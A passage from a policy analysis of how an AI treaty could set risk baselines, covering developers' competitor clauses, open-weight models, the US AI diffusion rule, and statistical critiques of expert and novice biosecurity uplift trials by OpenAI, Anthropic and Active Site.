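OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, sets more conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Finally, it must remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The requirement to remain more protective limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit drops whenever the other developer weakens its safeguards.

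Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made the company's adoption of some protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped that sentence but lets the company relax its security against theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. According to Stelling and colleagues, it also lets the company justify a deployment by comparing its marginal risk with that of competitors' models. They counted this against the company's score for defining how much risk it tolerates. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the less direct wording described earlier.

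GovAI identifies three things a company must establish before it can claim that lowering its safeguards is harmless.

1. The rival's model has exceeded a capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its safeguards without justification.
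2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider may not detect them by using the model. Two developers may also reach the same level of protection by different techniques. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways of judging their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's reliably.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. This requires a definition of "meaningful" and an estimate of how much each safeguard contributes, and the answer depends on the kind of risk.

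For deliberate misuse, GovAI lists three conditions under which total risk would stay the same: attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known model, so weakening its safeguards can help the attacker even if a more dangerous model already exists.

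Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people exposed, so a second unprotected model adds to them. In a GovAI example, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second could double that chance.

At higher levels of risk, marginal risk becomes misleading. In the comments on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that because only three to ten companies develop frontier models, each company's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another gives a counterexample in which three developers each carry an independent 80% risk of causing the harm. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, compared with 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%, without the third developer. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about 30 times smaller than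 the total, even though its own activity was 80% likely to cause the harm.

Companies mainly argue that costly safeguards are wasted if they don't make the world safer. That is reasonable for one company acting alone, but it fails if they all reason this way. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes in its baseline the systems it expects competitors to build, every company could justify being reckless. GovAI describes two ways this could happen. One careless developer could lead the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could accumulate unnoticed.

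A clause that refers to the least protected rival lowers the safety standard, but other industries use relative baselines that raise it. European transport regulation has a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves over time, but the comparison is with the safest systems, so the standard rises as engineering improves.

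GovAI reads the EU's Code of Practice as allowing a company to compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it, but finds it less clear whether the same applies to safety measures. A treaty would have to address this explicitly, or the parties could adopt competitor clauses of their own.

### Controlling what anyone can already download

The case for a moving baseline is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them. Strict obligations on a closed model would achieve little if an equally capable open one were already in circulation, as with foreign availability in export control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers company frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

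The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns this argument into a procedure. Its authors are Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models and so has an interest in the rules. They match the level of scrutiny to how an open release compares with the best closed models:

- a release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring
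- a release that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance
- a release well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry

This scale has the drift problem built in. In the arithmetic above, suppose a developer publishes an open model equal to the fifth closed release when the closed frontier has reached the tenth. The open model doubles the user's chance of success compared with the fixed baseline, but it may receive the lightest treatment because it is only half as good as the frontier. The framework warns that small increases across successive releases can compound, and it recommends periodic reviews of whether the release threshold should change, but its scale doesn't include a comparison with the fixed baseline.

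The effect of restricting closed models depends on how far open models lag behind. If each release multiplies the chance of success by 1.15 and open models trail by five releases, the best closed model offers about twice the chance of success of any model people can download, and restricting it delays that gain until open models catch up. If open models trail by one release, the restriction prevents a gain of only 15% and soon becomes irrelevant.

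The lag appears to be short for some models, though current evidence doesn't establish a figure. The framework is written for open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and describes open-weight models as increasingly reaching that level. General test scores would not establish the lag for misuse, because safeguards also affect how much help a user gets. A strong closed model that refuses dangerous requests may help an attacker less than a weaker open one whose safeguards someone has removed. According to the framework, a few steps of further training can often remove safeguards, and a skilled team can republish the altered model for others to use. The effective lag for misuse may therefore be shorter than the lag in general ability.

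Other factors make the lag longer. The largest open models require substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, so not everyone who can download them can use them. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, which makes the missing knowledge harder to restore by further training. A user can still supply the information from elsewhere, though. A listing body would have to measure the lag for each dangerous task, with safeguards removed and the computing power an attacker could plausibly obtain.

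The lag also depends on developers' decisions. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3. It then widened access and published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, the model did not raise the baseline of what people could download. A purely moving baseline would take the speed of that rise as given, but a treaty covering such releases could affect it.

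A treaty could use a fixed baseline to determine how dangerous a capability is, and a comparison with available models to determine which obligations are still worth imposing. Whether wide availability should ever remove a capability from a tier is a separate decision.

### A legal threshold that moved with open models

The US government wrote a moving baseline into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the export rule described earlier and usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence for closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations.

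The threshold did move with open models. The exemption for closed models that had used fewer operations than the most advanced published one allowed the scale to "float upwards", in the words of ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's analysis. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another firm, confirms that the exemption applied even to closed models above 10^26. If C is the number of operations behind the most demanding published model, the effective threshold was

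max(10^26, C)

The American licensing threshold could rise but not fall. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models between 10^26 and that figure would no longer need a licence. Because the rule compared closed models with any published model, a developer in another country could apparently raise the threshold. Under a treaty with the same rule, a state outside the treaty could weaken its members' obligations.

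Exporters could classify their own models using government guidance or technical opinions from federal agencies, or ask the department for a ruling. But they would have needed to know how much computation a rival had used, which developers don't always publish. Comparing how much two models help an attacker would be even harder.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to begin complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. GAO did not review the planned rescission because the department had not taken the formal steps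 to carry it out, although people often describe the diffusion rule as already rescinded. Pillsbury, a law firm, concluded after GAO's decision that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

### When the control group's tools contain AI

Researchers can only run a trial against a baseline that exists in practice. Amazon's framework compares its models with "internet search", but major search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with ordinary internet access already has some help from AI. A trial that gave its control group "the internet" in 2023 used a different baseline from one that did so in 2026, even if both reports describe it in the same words.

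Researchers can block AI tools for the control group, as one laboratory trial with novices did. This recreates an older baseline, but few real users work under those conditions. Some participants may also get around the block. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 40% succeed with it, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%, and the measured risk ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1. That could move the capability down a tier.

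A trial with three groups would address part of the problem. One group would have no AI, another would have the ordinary internet with whatever AI it contains, and the third would have the same internet access plus the system under test. If their success rates were 10%, 16% and 40%, the system's gain would be 30 points over no AI and 24 points over today's internet. The 6-point difference would come from AI already in everyday tools. Reporting both gains would show how much the baseline had drifted, but adding a third group of the same size would mean recruiting 50% more people.

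A control group blocked from using AI still differs from a group in 2023. Its members may have learned the subject from chatbots at school or work, and websites they consult may contain AI-written text. Researchers could save a collection of documents and software from the chosen year and restrict the control group to it, but they would have to assemble it soon, before more of the old material disappears.

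### One baseline for many countries

A treaty baseline also has to work in countries with very different resources. People with fast internet access, well-equipped laboratories and experienced colleagues can do a lot without AI. People who lack these may gain more from an AI system, or less, depending on what they lack. The following hypothetical success rates show both effects for the same system and task.

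| Country | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: good information, laboratories and experts | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Y: good laboratories, few experts | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6 |
| Z: few laboratories or experts | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |

The system adds most in country Y, because it supplies advice that people there cannot get from colleagues. In country Z it supplies the same advice, but few people have the equipment to use it. A treaty threshold of 20 points would put the system in the top tier if the trial took place in Y, but in a lower tier if it took place in X or Z. By risk ratio, Z would rank above X.

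Separate national baselines would fit local conditions better, but they would defeat the purpose of a common list. A developer would face different obligations for the same model in different countries and could release it from the country with the lightest ones. Users elsewhere could still reach it online, or download it if its parameters were public. An average across countries would also be flawed, because attackers aren't limited to average conditions and can travel or recruit helpers abroad.

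It would be more workable to apply one reference baseline everywhere, with a named set of information sources, software, equipment and access to advice. Inspectors could reproduce it and states would know what the result meant, though it would not describe any country exactly. To avoid missing cases like country Y, the listing body could also test a second reference group with good equipment but no expert help, and use the larger of the two gains.

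Countries also differ in their ability to withstand an attack. The open-weight framework calls this societal resilience, which includes cybersecurity and the screening of DNA orders, and concludes that the same capability can be above or below the risk threshold depending on the society that receives it. Defences affect marginal risk but not uplift, so a treaty could set tiers by uplift over the common baseline and let states with weaker defences add stricter rules at home. Those rules would not bind a developer who published a model elsewhere.

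## Choosing the user: uplift to novices and uplift to experts

A baseline specifies what people can use without the AI system, but not who those people are. The same model can add a great deal to one person's abilities and almost nothing to another's. Researchers usually contrast novices, who have little or no training in the field, with experts, who have a doctorate in it or equivalent practice, but studies apply these labels differently. For a trial in June 2026, Anthropic recruited chemists with PhDs and called them non-experts, apparently because they did not specialise in weapons. If a treaty said only "novice" or "expert", testing teams could choose different participants and reach different tiers.

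### Why the gain depends on the user

Novices almost never succeed at a difficult task on their own, so a model could help them a lot, but they may not notice when its advice is wrong. Experts ask more precise questions and catch more errors, but on routine work they already succeed most of the time and gain little except speed.

These effects combine in a hypothetical ten-step task where a single mistake ruins the result and the model's advice is right on 90% of steps.

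- Novices get half the steps right on their own, so they complete the task 0.5^10 of the time, or 0.1%. If they follow all of the model's advice, they complete it 0.9^10 of the time, or 35%.
- Experts facing an unfamiliar task get 80% of steps right on their own and complete it 11% of the time. With the model, they also correct four out of five of its errors, so they get 98% of steps right and complete the task 82% of the time.
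- Experts facing a routine task get 98% of steps right on their own, and the model doesn't improve on that.

The model adds 35 percentage points for novices, 71 for experts on the unfamiliar task and none for experts on the routine one. A trial with experts could therefore put the model in a high or low tier, depending on whether the testers chose a task the experts already knew.

In September 2026 Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge a model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In chemistry tests three months earlier, Anthropic found that an earlier model gave more help to users with more expertise. But Anthropic also reported that several specialists who tested another model in April concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One of them cautioned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own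 field. If so, novices will overrate a model's help, and trials need graders who know the subject.

### Two groups that both double their success

Suppose a million novices and a thousand experts attempt the same dangerous task, and a model doubles the success rate in each group.

| Group | People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Added successes if everyone tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
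| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 2 | 10 |
| Experts | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 2 | 50 |

A treaty that ranked by risk ratio would treat the two gains as equal. Yet the thousand experts add five times as many successes as the million novices. In practice very few people in either group would try, so the number of attempts matters as much as the gain per attempt:

| Share of novices who try | Share of experts who try | Successes added by novices | Successes added by experts |
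|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the same share of each group tries, experts always rank first. Novices rank first only when a novice is more than five times as likely to try as an expert. An uplift trial can't measure how many people would try, because its participants are volunteers doing what the researchers ask. A listing body would have to estimate that number from criminal cases and intelligence reports, and the estimate could decide the ranking.

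The success rates in this example would also be very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, researchers would need about 2.4 million novices or about 430 experts in each group. The expert trials that companies have published are far smaller.

### The dispute over whom to test

People who work on AI and biosecurity disagree about which group the trials should recruit. Critics of novice trials argue that experts benefit from a new ability well before beginners do, because experts know what to ask and can judge the answers. By the time a novice can complete a difficult procedure with a model's help, people with partial training will have been using similar models for some time to get past the steps that had stopped them. A company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial could keep releasing stronger models in the meantime.

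These critics also point to past attackers. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The critics therefore worry most about a user who has some training but lacks a specific piece of knowledge, some equipment or a way past one step.

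One argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. The United States has about 300 million people, of whom roughly 200,000 have PhDs in biology. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, there are about 300 dangerous novices and an expected 0.2 dangerous experts, so there is probably no dangerous expert.

With the success rates in the example above, 300 novices would add 0.003 successes and 0.2 experts would add 0.01, so experts would still come first. If the model raised the novices' success rate by 0.004 percentage points instead of 0.001, they would add 0.012 successes, more than the experts. No feasible trial could distinguish a gain of 0.001 points from one of 0.004, so the calculation doesn't settle which group comes first.

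The calculation also assumes that the wish to cause mass harm is equally common among people with and without training. Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 attacks show that trained people sometimes act on such a wish, though two cases are too few to estimate how often. People who intend harm may also seek out training or recruit someone who has it. An expert's attempt would probably do more damage than a novice's.

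The claim that experts benefit first holds only for tasks that experts cannot yet do. If experts can already do a task, a model can enlarge the pool of capable people only by helping those with less training. Novices, or people with a general science degree, are therefore the right participants for tests on known threats, and experts are the right participants for tests on novel ones. Anthropic's thresholds divide users in roughly this way, with CB-1 covering known weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones.

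### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. It recruited 50 people with PhDs in biology and 50 students with some training in the subject. In each group, some participants had GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, so that refusals would interfere less with measuring what the model could do. Participants answered questions about creating a biological threat, and OpenAI scored the answers out of 10.

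| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more on both measures, as critics of novice trials would expect. But none of the gains was statistically significant, so the difference between the cohorts is even weaker evidence. Even if OpenAI split the 50 experts evenly, a trial of that size reliably detects only a large effect, enough to lift the average person with the model above about 79% of the control group. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so these results are of little use for judging current models.

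Anthropic has since run similar trials on several Claude models. Biologists with PhDs write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a difficult virology task. One group uses a version of the model without safeguards, and the control group has only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring scheme, which includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

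| Model | People with the model | People without it | Average score with it | Average score without it | Critical failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10 | 11 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 | 6 | Chart only | 0.37 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 4.3 |

Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on average as the control group. The control score in the table is the Opus 4.5 group's average divided by 1.97. The 2026 scores come from a May 2026 literature survey, because Anthropic published them as a chart. The six people in the 2026 control group served as the comparison for both models.

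Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic decided it would treat the result as an important signal if participants with the model scored more than twice as high as the control group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. They narrowly missed both thresholds. The score ratio would have reached 2 if the 11 people in the control group had averaged about half a percentage point less, so missing that threshold depended heavily on who happened to be in the control group.

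Participants also had more time in the Opus 4.5 trial, four days compared with two in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed the later control group's higher average to the extra time, so it compared each model only with its own control group. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. Because the test conditions differed, a treaty body still could not treat the ratios as points on one scale.

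For Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the threshold from fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average to fewer than 1.8, reasoning that the task followed a known, published procedure. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far from meeting the new one. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that it might revise the figure, and a stricter threshold may be right for this task. But if a treaty body changed a tier's threshold between two tests, it could not tell whether a different result came from the model or the new threshold.

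Anthropic called the improvement over the control group significant. A trial with groups of 12 and 6 can reliably detect only a very large effect, one that lifts the average person using the model above about 92% of the control group. An effect that reaches significance in such a small trial is probably large, although the trial may exaggerate it.

No participant in any of these groups wrote a complete protocol. The best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. The uplift in the rate of working protocols was therefore zero, but people with Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as people without it. A listing body that used the success rate as its measure would have seen no change from one model to the next until someone succeeded, even as people working with the models came close.

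Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with the same model. Five protocols are too few to establish a difference, but the biologists may have contributed little to the result. If so, comparing novices with experts would not be useful for such a task, because anyone who could run the model would get roughly the same protocol, though the difference in training would still matter in the laboratory.

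### Judging whether a model can replace a specialist

None of these protocol trials tests CB-2 directly, because that threshold concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic assesses it by combining expert ratings, planning exercises and automated tests.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work through a scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no help beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. The median rating was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise each wrote a plan with the model in up to 16 hours, and graders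 found no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

Before Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make experts more productive in general. Almost any useful tool gives experts some uplift, so a criterion for expert users has to be based on what the help lets them do that they couldn't do before.

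In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Its strongest evidence that the model did cross the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease expert on scientific quality and feasibility.

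Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise did not show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. The groups were also so small that, if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two of the six places one time in five by chance. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, which suggests a very large gain in speed, although no team worked without AI to confirm it. A trial that counted only successes would miss a gain in speed.

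In the June trial with chemists, seven used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the control group but gave no scores. With three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad participant could change the result.

Anthropic weighed these signs against several weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to build on the user's plan even after detecting flaws in it. Anthropic also could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. It still thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. A treaty that ranked capabilities by how much they help experts would have reason to put such a model in a high tier, but the model stays below the CB-2 threshold because it doesn't replace the specialist. Anthropic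 nonetheless added filters to the general release that block frontier biology research, and offered the unrestricted abilities only to vetted users.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. It treated the model as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, and as posing no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September it repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. According to Anthropic, the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

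The two groups swapped rank between June and September, which is to be expected with so few teams and a small real difference. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, while specialists kept a modest edge because they spotted fine technical points. Anthropic agreed and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2.

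### How few experts the judgment depends on

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected to how the company had reached that judgment. The company's case depends mostly on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and only three of those experts rated the chemical scenarios. Two of them rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

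No expert rated Mythos 5.1 as highly as a world-leading specialist. If nine experts took part and were a random sample of qualified people, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 28% of all such experts giving the top rating. Nine people are therefore too few to show that top ratings would be rare. The rule Anthropic set in April requires agreement from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three, so a panel of three chemists would have to be unanimous. Real panels also aren't random samples, because a company chooses people who are available and willing to sign its agreements.

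The reviewers found it highly concerning that Anthropic had not asked third parties for a preliminary assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although outside groups had tested it for other risks. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too little computing effort, which would understate its abilities, and estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times as many resources. They recommended more experts, new automated tests and independent assessments, and warned that long exercises with human graders may become impractical as models improve faster.

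The more serious problem for a treaty is that the same company chose the experts, wrote the rating scale and made the final decision. An inspector would need at least the individual ratings, a description of each expert's training and a rule for combining the scores that was fixed before anyone saw them.

### No laboratory trial with experts

All of these exercises ended with written work, and Anthropic notes that a large gap remains between a perfect protocol and a successful experiment, even for experts. The May 2026 literature survey found laboratory trials with novices, including one with 153 people, but none that measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. No such trial with experts appears to have been published by early October 2026. OpenAI published laboratory work in December 2025, but it tested how well a model could improve a procedure, not how much the model helped experts.

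Experts are difficult to test partly because they differ so much. A researcher three years out of a PhD and a professor with twenty years of experience both count as experts, but their results would differ. Random assignment would probably balance the groups well enough with about a hundred experts, but with ten, one group could easily end up with most of the experienced people.

A crossover trial would reduce this problem. Each expert completes one task with the model and another, equally difficult task without it, and half use the model first. Researchers compare each person's two results, so differences between people no longer obscure the effect. If r is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks, a crossover trial needs about (1 − r)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts would give as precise an estimate as forty in an ordinary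 trial.

In a crossover trial, experts who use the model first may learn something from it that helps them on the second task, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Two tasks are also rarely equally hard for everyone. And the trial would still need more than 200 experts to detect the rise from 5% to 10% in the example above. In some specialised fields, that would be a large share of the qualified people, and each of them might have to spend weeks in the laboratory.

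## Running a laboratory trial with novices

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people usually learn by watching others and practising, so a good written plan may not be enough. The most direct way to find out whether an AI system can supply that skill is to have people attempt laboratory work, give only some of them the system, and compare how many in each group succeed.

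The largest published trial of this kind ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The researchers gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could produce anything dangerous. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring liquids and an exercise in measuring RNA.

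Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

### How the researchers made the comparison fair

A trial's results describe the kind of people it recruited. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. "Novice" therefore meant someone with little laboratory experience, but not necessarily someone who knew no biology. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing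 the study, and attendance averaged 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone planning an attack would have different reasons to persist or give up.

Random assignment ensures that only chance decides who gets the AI models. An independent statistician made the draw with public random numbers from a US government service, using a time that the researchers had registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the outcome. The draw put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the control group. Chance can still leave the groups uneven. In the AI group, 12 people had a bachelor's degree, compared with 3 in the control group, though the groups' average scores for earlier biology experience were close, at 5.0 and 4.4 out of 30.

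Researchers register their analysis in advance because they could otherwise look at the data and then pick the measure or test that gives the most striking result. Registration also reassures readers when a funder has an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped pay for this trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

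Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before the trial began. They registered the detailed statistical plan after it had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers of successes, and cut the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little starting material to reach it. Both changes were made before the analysts could see the groups, so they could not have been chosen to favour one side.

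The registered test was one-sided, so it could show that AI helped people but not that it made them perform worse. A one-sided test needs fewer people than a two-sided test, which can detect an effect in either direction.

Blind scoring prevents scorers from favouring one group, even unintentionally. Each participant had a code and a pseudonym. Two coordinators, who took no part in designing, scoring or analysing the trial, collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone tested them. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, which might have changed how hard they tried. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration in surveys, so any such effect was probably small.

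The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, including how to write requests and deal with false answers. Training is part of elicitation, the effort and skill used to get the best performance out of a model. Without training, a trial might underrate a model because novices don't know how to use it. Everyone took the course before being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups differed only in access to the models. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

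Four hours may not have been enough. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably better at cell culture.

The control group's devices and network blocked AI websites and the AI answers that search engines display. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging, so they couldn't ask a human expert. The rules forbade studying the tasks outside the sessions. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasional use of AI tools, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, although other participants may have used AI without admitting it.

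### What the trial found

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates for each task, and the paper gives the intervals.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4 points | −9 to 17 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 points | −2 to 28 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 points | −15 to 9 |
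| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 6 points | −5 to 18 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 4 points | −6 to 13 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 point | −10 to 7 |

Every interval includes zero. The last row is based on four people with AI and five without. Its risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

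The benefit of AI was clearest in cell culture. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions or finished every task early. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the groups. The smaller analysis excluded similar numbers from each group, 13 with AI and 12 without, but people who drop out of an AI group may differ from those who drop out of a control group. The main analysis avoids this problem by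 keeping everyone and counting dropouts as failures.

Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately, using a 5% significance threshold for each rather than a stricter one. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. They argue that a stricter threshold would be excessive because each task measures a different skill.

After the trial, because few participants had completed the core tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls those estimates towards each other, on the assumption that AI helps similarly across tasks. It also allows for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that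 the true effect has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the model pools the tasks, using the better results on other tasks to adjust an estimate based on nine successes. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all the tasks. If AI helps with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, the pooled estimate overstates the benefit for the whole sequence.

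### Why more progress did not lead to more completions

The researchers also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached that step. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it counts them differently.) A statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

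Chance explains part of the contrast between these steps and the final result. So few people finished all three core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. Many more people reached the early steps, so one or two lucky participants mattered less there.

DNA assembly also seems to have held the AI group back. Chat records show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, though, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they often made mistakes. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Nobody could complete the core sequence of tasks without assembling DNA, so faster progress on other tasks did not raise the completion rate.

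The people who finished also seem to have been unusually capable. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had completed the core. If success at the two had been independent, about 2.2% of the control group (18.4% × 11.8%) and 2.8% of the AI group (15.6% × 18.2%) would have managed both. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same people tended to succeed at both. The final result therefore depended on how many of these people were randomly assigned to each group, and they may have needed AI least. A test of non-verbal reasoning, which most participants took at the end, also predicted who succeeded at cell culture, while earlier biology experience did not.

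The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four. If random assignment had given the AI group slightly more capable people, that group would have led on nearly every step without any help from AI.

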